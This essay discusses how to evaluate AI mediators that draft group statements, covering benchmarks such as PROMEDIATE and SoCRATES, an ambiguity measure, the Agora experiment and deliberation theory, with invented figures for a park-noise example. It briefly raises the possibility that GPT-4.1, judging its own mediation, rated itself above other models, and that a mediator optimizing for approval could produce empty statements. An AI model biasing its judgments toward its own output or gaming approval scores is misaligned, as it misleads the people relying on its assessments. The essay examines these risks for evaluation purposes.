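Experts could check vaccine notes against medical evidence, but no such evidence can settle what a town should do about noise in its park. People evaluating a group statement on that kind of question have to decide what would count as failure, preferably before they see any results.

### Steps for an evaluator

Suppose an AI mediator uses residents' opinions to draft a statement on evening noise, and the council wants to know how good the system is. The council should first write down what it intends to claim about the system and what result would refute that claim. For example, if the claim is that the statement represents the town, the council could agree in advance that the claim is false if the statement omits a position that at least a tenth of residents took.

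Without such a commitment, evaluators can explain away almost any result. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested AI mediators on their benchmark, *PROMEDIATE*, and found that agreement often fell right after interventions that their judge had rated highly. They suggest that good mediation sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open. That may be true, but if a rise and a fall in agreement both count in the mediator's favour, evaluators can't use changes in agreement to identify a bad mediator.

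Next, the council should score every system's output by every system's criterion. It could take one statement each from Polis, the AI mediator and a human mediator, then ask a fresh sample of residents to vote on each, rank all three and rate how helpful each is. The figures below are invented.

| Source of the statement | Group-informed consensus | Place in head-to-head votes | Note intercept | Residents' positions included, out of 10 |
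|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | 0.55 | 2nd | 0.41 | 4 |
| AI mediator | 0.53 | 1st | 0.46 | 6 |
| Human mediator | 0.48 | 3rd | 0.44 | 7 |

Polis and the AI mediator each score highest on the criterion they optimize, which shows only that the optimization works. The AI mediator's close second place on group-informed consensus is more informative, because its designers weren't aiming for that score. But the first three measures all depend on approval, so a statement that pleases people for a bad reason could score highest on all of them. The human mediator does best in the last column, which comes from readers who compared each text with the original opinions.

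These readers should not have taken part in the discussion, and they shouldn't know who or what wrote each statement. Judging the system also requires statements from many groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference between two mediators, the council needs about 194 independent judgements. Five readers of the same pair count for fewer than five independent judgements, because a badly written statement affects all of them. If their judgements correlate at 0.2, the council needs about 350 judgements, five for each of 70 pairs.

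The human mediator should get the same number of rounds as the machine, unlike the mediators in the Habermas Machine study, who wrote only one draft. Other groups should exchange views without a mediator, with the same amount of time and the same chance to reply to one another, and then vote on texts they have written themselves. If those groups do as well, neither mediator adds much.

The council should also repeat its questions a few weeks later, when participants have had time to talk to their neighbours. It needs to account for people who don't reply. If 100 people endorsed the statement, 60 answer the second survey and 51 of them still endorse it, the council can't just report 85%, because the true figure could be from 51% to 91%, depending on the views of the 40 who didn't answer.

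Finally, the council should check whether people who endorse the statement agree on what it means. Nearly everyone can support "reasonable" evening noise and still disagree about whether any given party is too loud.

### Measuring vagueness

Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. Their groups of five got informative ones, but the researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for much larger and more diverse groups.

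Sally Dong, Luke Thorburn and colleagues propose a way to measure the problem in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. Their measure, DELTA, treats ambiguity as disagreement about what a text implies in practice. Raters apply a policy to concrete cases and answer two questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? A rater who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" counts as 1, and a rater who gives the opposite answers counts as 0. Someone who says the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case counts as 0.5. If x is the raters' average:

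ambiguity for one case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

This is twice the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict. It ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same clear answer, to 1, when the average is one half. The DELTA score is the mean over all cases.

In the next example, ten residents apply two statements to three cases.

| Case | "Evening noise should be reasonable": x | Ambiguity | "No amplified music after 9 p.m.": x | Ambiguity |
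|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unamplified brass band at 8 p.m. | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Acoustic guitar at 10 p.m. | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Party with loudspeakers at 11 p.m. | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| DELTA score | | 0.73 | | 0.12 |

The scores depend on the cases and raters, so two statements' scores can be compared only if the same kind of raters applied both statements to the same cases.

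The formula can give a clear but narrow rule a high ambiguity score, because cases the rule doesn't address count as ambiguous. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule against using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. If every rater says the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, x is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1, the same as if half the raters had said "permitted" and half "prohibited". Evaluators should split the score into individual raters' uncertainty and disagreement between raters, and report the two separately.

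A bland statement can also get a perfect score. If all ten residents agreed that "the park is for everyone" permits the band, the guitar and the party, the statement's ambiguity would be 0. To catch this, evaluators should also count how many cases a statement rules out. That count would be 0 for this statement and at least 1 for the 9 p.m. rule, which clearly rules out the party.

### Checking the measure against people

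Human raters are expensive, so Dong and colleagues mostly use language models. They use OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the cases and invent 30 people with differing interests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer on those people's behalf.

To test the simulated raters, the team wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a narrow ban on true threats to a commitment to truth, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The simulated and human scores ranked the policies in a moderately similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48. With only 20 policies, the rough 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.76, so the simulated raters could be fairly good or nearly useless. They still did much better than a language model that simply rated how ambiguous each policy was.

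A second test suggests that direct ratings do badly because they reflect how vague a policy sounds rather than how differently people apply it. Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sound vague but that two opposing camps apply in the same way, and ten that sound concrete but that the camps apply differently. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous. Direct ratings by language models put the 20 policies in nearly the reverse order.

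The researchers designed this set to produce misleading direct ratings, so it can't show how often wording is misleading in practice. But misleading wording is a real problem. For example, a rule that new commercial buildings must be "net zero" on completion sounds exact, but it leaves unclear whether a developer can comply by paying for a forest in another country.

### What the null result rules out

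Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, because people can postpone their disagreement until someone has to apply the text. They tested this on Taiwan's Uber conversation and three Austrian climate conversations. In each, they used the statements that enough people in both opinion groups had voted on, which came to between 63 and 133 per conversation.

Dong and colleagues found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging scores in their main analysis. They then varied the minimum number of votes a statement needed to be included, and still found no stable positive relationship. In the Austrian energy conversation, the relationship was weakly negative, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of cutoffs.

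They also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly for ambiguity. In groups that began with members on both sides, the more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

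Together, these results are evidence against vagueness being an easy and reliable way to get broad approval, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. Suppose the true correlation between ambiguity and bridging is 0.3, and the simulated scores correlate with human ones at 0.48. The measured correlation would then average about 0.14. With this many statements, a correlation needs to be roughly 0.17 to 0.25 to reach statistical significance, so the effect would usually go undetected in any one conversation. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.29, which would be hard to miss in all four conversations. Even this calculation is optimistic, because nobody has compared the simulated raters with people on Polis statements. GPT-5 also translated all the statements into English, which could have added or removed ambiguity.

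Another limitation of the assembly data is that they include only winning statements. One statement might win because it is precise and sensible, and another because it is too vague to offend anyone. Both would have high approval, so comparing winners could hide how much vagueness helped the second statement in the earlier rounds.

A correlation among ordinary Polis statements also can't show what a system would find if it searched for statements that win approval. Few people on Polis try to write the emptiest sentence that will get votes, but a model choosing among thousands of drafts for a thousand people might well find one. Researchers could test this by running the same system for groups of 5, 50 and 500, with increasing numbers of drafts, and having human raters apply each winning statement to concrete cases. If Tessler and colleagues' warning is right, the winning statements should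 become more ambiguous or rule out fewer cases as the groups grow.

### When language models play all the parts

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models play the people in a dispute and another model judge how well the mediator did. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated negotiations based on 40 real disputes, including one over a hospital closure. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, plays the parties. The mediator can speak between their turns but can't see their private priorities.

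A judge model reads the finished conversation and rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. They do this for a run with the mediator (M) and a run without one (U), and calculate:

consensus gain = 100 × (M − U) / (1 − U)

Suppose the parties score 1, 2 and 3 on three topics without a mediator, which average 0.25 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With a mediator they score 2, 3 and 4, which average 0.50. The gain is 100 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 33, meaning the mediator closed a third of the remaining gap. The best of the eight mediators tested, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average gain of 34.4. The eight did not include the strongest models of the time, so other AI mediators might score higher.

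The formula makes losses look larger when the parties would nearly have agreed without help. A drop of 0.1 counts as −13 if U is 0.25, but as −100 if U is 0.9. A few runs like the second can dominate an average. This may partly explain why mediators' scores fell so sharply when the researchers told the parties to be accommodating.

The choice of disputes could also inflate the scores. Yun and colleagues kept a dispute only if it ended in deadlock in three runs without a mediator. Some of those deadlocks will have been bad luck, so a new run would tend to go better even if the mediator did nothing. Adding a mediator that never speaks would show how much of the gain comes from selecting disputes this way.

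PROMEDIATE uses a simpler measure, the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. A mediator could score well on it by making everyone more polite, because the judge, GPT-4.1, scores each pair of parties on five aspects of agreement, one of which is a cooperative tone. If tone improves from 0.4 to 0.9 and the other four aspects don't change, the average rises by 10 percentage points. In the hardest negotiations, agreement rose by about as much (10.65 points) with the more sophisticated of the two mediators, and by 6.83 points with no mediator.

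One advantage of this test is that mediators can fail it. When the parties tended to avoid conflict, agreement rose by 17.5 points without a mediator but by only 14.3 and 13.3 points with the two AI mediators.

### How the criterion returns through the judge

Both benchmarks compare their judges with human readers. In PROMEDIATE, three computer science students read pairs of conversation excerpts and agreed with the judge 91% of the time about which showed more consensus. In SoCRATES, the judge's scores correlated at 0.82 with those of two human raters. Yun and colleagues call these raters experts, but they were graduate students rather than professional negotiators. A researcher trained in negotiation supervised them, and they used the same scoring rules as the judge. Scores from untrained online workers correlated with the students' scores at only 0.33, either because the workers were careless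 or because they had a different idea of what agreement looks like.

This kind of validation shows that the judge reads transcripts much as trained people do. Neither benchmark included real disputants, so the validation doesn't show that they would respond to a mediator as DeepSeek or Claude does when playing a disputant.

Another problem is that SoCRATES uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the parties and judge the result, and also tests it as one of the eight mediators. DeepSeek finished third, so the judging wasn't obviously biased in its favour, and the scores were similar when another model was the judge.

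PROMEDIATE gives more reason for concern because GPT-4.1 judged its own mediation. The model rated how well each mediator addressed four kinds of problem, such as negative emotions and failures of communication. In a comparison of three models on one negotiation, it gave itself 4.84 out of 5 and the other two 3.79 and 3.87, although one of them, o4-mini, had raised agreement slightly more than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have handled these problems better, or its ratings may be biased toward its own writing. A second judge could help distinguish these explanations.

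The prompt for PROMEDIATE's more sophisticated mediator also lists the four kinds of problem that the judge scores as things to look for. This should have given it a large advantage, but it beat the simpler mediator on this measure in only two of four settings. Across individual interventions, the judge's ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster.

SoCRATES already contains the data for a more independent test. Each simulated party has 100 points to divide among the topics by how much it cares about each. The consensus gain measure doesn't use these points, so a mediator that persuades one side to give up everything can score as well as one that finds a good trade. Researchers could use the points to check how well the final deal serves each party. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out fairness, trust and the parties' satisfaction.

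### Scoring quality apart from support

*Agora* shows what a separate quality score can add. In the experiment, 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic workers, and tried to win the support of 90 people the researchers had interviewed. GPT-4.1 predicted each interviewee's reaction, and the students whose policies got the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus. Some students could hear clips of the interviewees explaining their views, while the others saw only how support changed.

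Both groups ended up with about 70–75% predicted support. Going by support alone, the researchers would have concluded that the clips made no difference. But they also scored the drafts for quality:

quality = validity × (specificity / 3 + justification / 2 + perspective) / 3

Validity is 0 for nonsense and 1 for a genuine proposal. Specificity runs from 0 to 3, justification from 0 to 2, and perspective is 1 if the text acknowledges a competing concern and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.46 for students who could hear the clips and 0.35 for those who could not, a difference just short of statistical significance. Almost all of the difference came from the perspective score, which was 0.59 in the first group and 0.31 in the second.

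One student who couldn't hear the clips described trying to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement". The Polis data can't rule out this behaviour, which appeared here when people were deliberately writing for approval. But that approval was only predicted by GPT-4.1, and real voters might have seen through the extra words.

Agora's quality score has its own bias, because a brief concession is worth a third of the maximum score and can lift a vague proposal above a more specific one. "Raise the minimum wage to $15 because workers cannot afford basic necessities" gets 2 for specificity, 2 for justification and 0 for perspective, which totals 0.56. "The minimum wage should rise because that helps people, but small businesses should get help" would probably get 1 on each, which totals 0.61. The perspective score also favours students who heard the clips,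 because the clips supplied the concerns that earn credit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored the drafts. It agreed closely with two human coders, but the comparison covered only 12 statements, which the coders had also used to refine the scoring rules. A fresh set of statements would have been a better test.

### Measures from deliberation research

Agora's scores for justification and perspective are adapted from the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) developed the index and illustrated it with a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders work through a discussion speech by speech and record only observable behaviour, including whether speakers propose compromises. An evaluator can't apply the index directly to the Habermas Machine, because its participants never talk to one another, but could adapt it to score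 their written opinions and critiques.

The index is based on Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that people should settle disputes by giving reasons that others could accept. A speaker who supports a proposal only with a personal story therefore gets a low score for justification. Agora's designers chose clips with personal stories because research suggests that these bridge political divides better than facts do. A clip that succeeds by their standard could still get a low justification score.

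Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that researchers have not established what score on the index counts as high or low quality, and they propose comparing discussions with an example of best practice. Li and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot beforehand raised groups' scores, but this doesn't show whether the discussions were good, only that they were better than those of the comparison groups.

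The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people's preferences fit their reasons. Participants rate a set of considerations about an issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do. The closer the two correlations are, the more consistent the pair. People can disagree about everything and still score well, as long as they disagree about the options as much as they disagree about the considerations.

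An AI mediator could fail this test by getting people to agree. Suppose the correlation between two residents' ratings is −0.2, and the correlation between their rankings is also −0.2, so there is no gap. The mediator then persuades them to support the same compromise on park noise, which raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.8. If their reasons, and so their ratings, haven't changed, the gap is now 1.0 and their consistency has fallen sharply.

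That result would be useful to a council that wants residents to reach a shared understanding of the problem. But the measure assumes that people who see an issue differently should also want different things. If one resident accepts a 9 p.m. limit to protect her children's sleep and another accepts it to keep the police away from his parties, most negotiators would call that a good deal.

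## What follows if deliberation changes people's standards

The deliberation that led residents to agree on a noise limit may also have changed their standards for a good agreement. If so, their approval afterwards is weaker evidence that the limit is a good one than it seems.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A process is good if its participants approve of it on reflection.
2. Taking part changes what participants count as a good process or a good statement.
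3. So their later approval cannot by itself show that the process was good.

Suppose a resident called Nadia joins the sessions on park noise believing that a group statement should list every serious disagreement. After three evenings with a mediator that favours statements people will endorse, she thinks a good statement is one that nearly everyone can sign. She gives the final text the highest rating, although it leaves out the dispute over late parties and so would have failed her old standard.

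The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. If reflective approval is enough to make a process good, Nadia's approval makes this one good, wherever her standard came from. But then any process could become good by converting people to its own standard, as a cult does. To avoid this, a defender of premise 1 has to add that approval counts only if people came by their standards in an acceptable way. With that addition, the conclusion follows, and evaluators need to know how the standards changed.

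### Whether approval makes a process good

Premise 1 is attractive because no expert can tell a town what to value. The designers of the Habermas Machine rely on participants' own reports. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the original experiments mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers suggest that crude pressure was rare, but the survey could easily have missed a gradual change in participants' standards, because such a change wouldn't feel like pressure.

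Approval "on reflection" also requires some understanding of the system. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, call for research on how misunderstandings of design choices, such as the ranking method, affect results. Sætra writes in Communications of the ACM that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. To test whether understanding affects approval, an evaluator could explain the selection rule to a random half of the participants. If 80% of the uninformed half approved of the process but 60% of the informed half did, a quarter of the uninformed half's approval would have depended on not knowing the rule.

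Participants also cannot approve on behalf of people who weren't there. Tessler and colleagues point out that a policy may affect far more people than discussed it. Premise 1 therefore works better as the claim that informed approval is evidence in a process's favour, which other facts can outweigh. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, observe that it is hard to evaluate the content of a consensus apart from the procedure behind it, but easy to condemn a procedure that relies on threats or manipulation.

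### Evidence on opinions and on standards

There is good evidence that deliberation changes opinions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI. In such a poll, organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A randomly chosen comparison group answered only the two surveys.

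The researchers measured how far participants kept their order when ranked by support for a proposal. That order stays the same if everyone becomes slightly more favourable, but it changes if some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics, even when the average stays the same. People who deliberated changed places more than the comparison group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, which is hard to explain as everyone moving towards the middle together. But the questions were about policies, so the results don't directly show what people think makes a process good.

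Two Australian cases come closer. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in the far north of Queensland. Twelve jurors considered five options, from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. The jurors also changed how they compared the options. Before deliberating, many assumed that the local community could gain only at the rainforest's expense. Afterwards, more of them thought the two interests could be compatible, and they agreed that the real choice was between closing the road and leaving it open in any form.

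The other case is a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic. Participants' preferences lined up on a scale from elitist to non-elitist before they deliberated, and mainly on one from republican to monarchist afterwards. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that political leaders had created the first scale by portraying the republic on offer as a politicians' project. If so, deliberation replaced the leaders' standard with one closer to the actual question. This explanation is plausible, but Dryzek and Niemeyer offer it as an alternative to another team's interpretation and don't test it.

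In both cases, people changed their standards for judging policies, but nobody measured, before and after, what they thought makes a process or a group statement good. The published Habermas Machine results don't measure this either. They cover changes in people's views and which text people preferred, with people choosing the group's statement over their own in 66.6% of cases. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin uses a one-year follow-up to ask instead whether participants become more deliberative voters. Direct evidence for premise 2 therefore seems to be missing.

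One small counterexample is Rogier de la Rive Box, who tried Polis but did not adopt its idea of consensus. Connor reports that de la Rive Box still thought people could reach consensus only through "physical discussion", and that his Dutch civic association began building its own alternative. He was a convener with firm views, so ordinary participants may be easier to influence. People who do adapt to a system's rule may only be following its incentives. For example, a Community Notes contributor can learn to predict verdicts without thinking they are right.

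### When a changed standard is learning

If Nadia's standard did change, she may have learned something, for example that councils use long lists of disagreements as an excuse to do nothing. Other people can check that reason, and it might have persuaded her before the sessions too. If she can only say that everyone else seemed happy with the statement, conformity is the more likely explanation.

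Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by asking participants to write down their standards before they start. Independent readers then apply each person's original standard to the finished process, because participants may remember their old standard inaccurately or apply it half-heartedly. Suppose 100 residents take part, with these invented results:

| | Approve by their later standard | Disapprove by their later standard |
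|---|---|---|
| Process passes their earlier standard | 62 | 9 |
| Process fails their earlier standard | 18 | 11 |

The council can report that 80 residents approve. The process also meets the standard that 62 of them started with, so a change of standards can't explain away their approval. It might explain away the approval of the other 18, so the council should look into their reasons. The council should also pay attention to the nine in the top right-hand corner, because they became harder to please and may have noticed a fault they didn't know to look for at the start.

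A process can meet the standards people held both before and after deliberation and still be bad, because both standards could be poor. For example, a resident might care only about how popular a statement is, both before and after deliberating. The earlier standard also has no special authority. In the republic case, a campaign may have produced it, and failing it could count in a process's favor.

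### A randomized test of standards

A council could test premise 2 directly by randomly assigning 900 people to three conditions of 300 each. In two of the conditions, participants deliberate in groups of five. The mediator selects the draft with the most predicted support in one, and the draft that covers the largest number of members' positions in the other. The same language model should write the drafts for both, so that only the selection rule differs. This is practical because designers can change the Habermas Machine's voting rule without replacing the rest of the system, as Tessler and colleagues explain.

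The remaining 300 people answer the same questions twice without deliberating. They are necessary because opinions can move closer together anyway, as they generally did in Goyal and colleagues' comparison groups, where people only answered two surveys.

Before and after deliberation, participants choose between pairs of statements on unrelated subjects, such as library opening hours. In each pair, one statement has more supporters and the other includes more of the positions people hold. The researchers tell participants both facts but don't say which matters more. The subjects are unrelated so that participants' loyalty to their own group's text doesn't affect their answers. Scoring every output by every system's criterion can't replace this step, because it compares texts, while premise 2 is about the people who judge them.

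The table gives the share of choices for the statement with more support, in two invented outcomes.

| Condition | Before | After, if each set follows its mediator | After, if both sets move the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator selects for support | 50% | 68% | 36% |
| Mediator selects for coverage | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| No deliberation | 50% | 51% | 49% |

In the first outcome, people who started out alike end up 34 points apart, and the only systematic difference between them is the mediator's rule, so the process is shaping their standards. Approval from people who used the support-based mediator would then be poor evidence that selecting for support was right, since people who used the other mediator would probably approve of the opposite.

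In the second outcome, both sets move about 14 points towards coverage whichever mediator they used, so the mediator's criterion can't explain much of the shift. People may have learned from reading other opinions that a popular statement can leave a lot out. But the two conditions share a language model and a format, and either could have pushed everyone in the same direction. If members of a group influence one another slightly, with a correlation of 0.1 in their answers, the margin of error on the difference between the mediators is about nine points. The observed gap of two points would then be compatible with a true gap as large as 11.

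The first outcome wouldn't rule out learning either, because people may come to appreciate a rule by watching it work, and each set has seen only one. The researchers could have the two sets swap mediators. If people's preferences follow whichever mediator they used last, mere exposure is the better explanation. If people who have seen both settle on the same criterion regardless of the order, learning becomes more plausible.

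### Whether agreement is the right aim

Even if a mediator doesn't change anyone's standards, its criterion may be bad. Critics of the Habermas Machine have focused on its pursuit of agreement, and several think its name misrepresents Habermas.

The designers named the machine after Habermas because, in their account, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. In a passage from 1996 that Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, Habermas held that only laws that can win the assent of all citizens in a properly constituted process of discussion are legitimate. But that is a test for laws and doesn't predict that discussions will end in agreement. Palomo Hernández cites an article from 2022 in which Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to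 impose their position. The discussion can still succeed if they never agree, and any result remains open to challenge. An abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association describes the machine's name as one of the last misinterpretations of Habermas before his death.

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine must produce agreement, so a discussion that reveals irreconcilable positions counts as a failure. The machine also takes as input preferences that people have formed elsewhere, whereas deliberation should help them work out what to prefer. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a system generates and how morally inclusive it is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* takes Volpe's main worry to be that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in forming views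 through communication. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), who argue that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems depoliticizes them and cuts out intermediaries such as parties and unions.

Nyhan and Titiunik's *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine study, raises a different limit. Ball, in *Can science save democracy?*, quotes them as saying that preventing democratic erosion requires equal attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. Their objection is to relying on public opinion alone, not to consensus as such, since a mayor could ignore even a town's complete agreement about its park.

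Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that the machine's statements are only proposals, which participants can criticize and reject. They add that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the group.

These replies answer part of the criticism, since a system that can describe a disagreement doesn't have to suppress it. But Palomo Hernández is right that the experiments always ended with a winning statement, however little the members liked it. The designers could easily change this by adding "no group statement" to the final ballot. The objection about autonomy is harder to answer, because members never reply to one another in the published procedure. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this format may do little for trust and empathy, and say it is unknown whether a proposal can last without them.

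Because preferences depend partly on the setting in which people express them, Revel and Pénigaud don't expect any system to discover a ready-made "collective will". They would use AI summaries to suggest directions, but oppose using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact.

They propose two criteria for such summaries. People should recognize themselves in the result, and they should have reflected on their aims in light of other people's values. If reflection changes someone's standards, a summary that fit them before deliberation may not fit them afterward. A convener could publish both versions so readers can see what changed.

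### Agreeing on the terms of disagreement

Dryzek and Niemeyer try to settle the dispute between consensus and pluralism by moving consensus to a different level. People can go on disagreeing about what to do while they agree about the terms of the disagreement, which the two call meta-consensus. It has three forms:

- People accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, though they rank them differently.
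- They accept that disputed beliefs are credible, though they don't share them.
- They agree on which options are acceptable or on what the choice is really about.

Their most striking case is a series of meetings in Colorado on HIV policy, with 60–70 participants who included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians campaigning against gay rights. One activist refused to go on unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue rather than a moral one, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue.

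Neither side converted the other. They eventually signed a statement that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. Each side then agreed to a measure it still found objectionable. The activists accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material for gay men. After the agreement, they nearly started arguing about whether being gay is a lifestyle choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

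Polis might well have missed this settlement, because it scores statements one at a time and each of these measures would have done badly with one of the camps. Participants also seem to have changed what they required of a group statement, since they stopped insisting that it adopt their own framing of the issue. But this is one case, and nobody recorded their standards at the start.

A mediator could aim for this kind of agreement by asking opponents of a 9 p.m. limit whether they regard children's sleep as a legitimate concern, and asking supporters the same about young people's need for somewhere to meet. In *The ends of deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek consider meta-consensus one of two outcomes that authentic deliberation should produce. The other, inter-subjective rationality, is closely related to the consistency between reasons and preferences that the Deliberative Reason Index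 measures.

The Habermas Machine's designers say that their system could also lead to "meta-consensus", but they use the term differently, to mean that people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair. That is approval of the process, and the argument about changed standards gives reason to doubt exactly this kind of evidence.

Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that their version is vulnerable too, because elites can influence which values and beliefs people treat as legitimate by attaching them to popular or unpopular symbols. Agreement on terms can also exclude people unfairly or come too early. A civil rights movement that accepted racist values as a legitimate side of the debate would have weakened its own case. They conclude that evaluators must examine both the content of such an agreement and the conditions that produced it.

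### Who chooses the rule

Letting participants choose the criterion is the obvious way to respect their standards, but they also need a rule for making that choice. Suppose 100 residents choose between total support, group-informed consensus and maximin, listed in order of increasing protection for small groups. If 45 prefer total support, 20 prefer group-informed consensus and 35 prefer maximin, no criterion has a majority.

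If the council adopts the rule with the most first choices, the town gets total support. If it compares the options in pairs, group-informed consensus wins, provided that residents at either end prefer this middle option to the opposite extreme. It then beats total support by 55 to 45 and maximin by 65 to 35. In a run-off between the two options with the most first choices, maximin beats total support by 51 to 49 if 16 of the 20 residents in the middle prefer it. The residents could vote on which method to use, but they would need a method for that vote too.

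One option is to fix the rule before the discussion starts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives first sign a "deliberation constitution", which would set the range of weights the system may give to endorsement, coverage of people's views and other goals. Nobody could then pick a rule because it favours a result they have already seen, and the discussion couldn't shape the standard people use to judge it.

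A range of weights may still leave the result open. Suppose statement A scores 0.80 for endorsement and 0.50 for coverage, while B scores 0.70 and 0.75. If endorsement gets 80% of the weight and coverage gets 20%, A wins by 0.74 to 0.71. If endorsement gets 60% and coverage gets 40%, B wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A constitution that allows any endorsement weight from 60% to 80% would let the facilitator choose the winner, so it should set an exact default. But if the rule is fixed, participants who learn during the discussion that it is a bad one cannot change it.

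Another way is to report the results under several rules, as in the bus-lane example, so that readers can see when the outcome depends on a value judgement. This suits Revel and Pénigaud's idea of a compass, since a council that is only looking for directions can accept more than one. It doesn't help much when the council must adopt a single bylaw, because the councillors then have to make the choice themselves. Somebody also has to decide which rules to include.

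The last option is a standing right to reopen the rule. Palomo Hernández treats this as a basic requirement of democratic debate, in which everything is open to challenge, including the procedure. Every choice of rule still rests on another choice, but the damage is limited because none of them is final. Tessler and colleagues give the real example of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, it gave weight to time on the waiting list and to the years of life a patient stood to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it took enough account of urgency. The process of revising it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and led to a new formula that weighed ten factors and that doctors and patient groups widely praised.

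Besides causing that delay, reopening can be overused, because the losers of every decision have a reason to demand it and people with more time can demand it more often. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* addresses a similar problem with challenges to a statement's wording. It suggests a basic limit of three challenges per person per round, with a higher limit for people from under-represented clusters. For someone whose cluster has a 10% share of representation, its formula gives 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.1), or 4.8 challenges. A similar limit could apply to motions to reopen the rule, although someone would have to set that limit too.

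The three approaches work best together. The council could fix an exact rule before the sessions, publish what the other rules would have selected, and let residents reconsider the rule only for the next consultation. This would prevent people from changing the rule to get the result they want, while still allowing them to act on what they learned. Past participants know most about how the rule worked, but using it may have changed their standards. The group that reviews it should therefore include residents who have never taken part.
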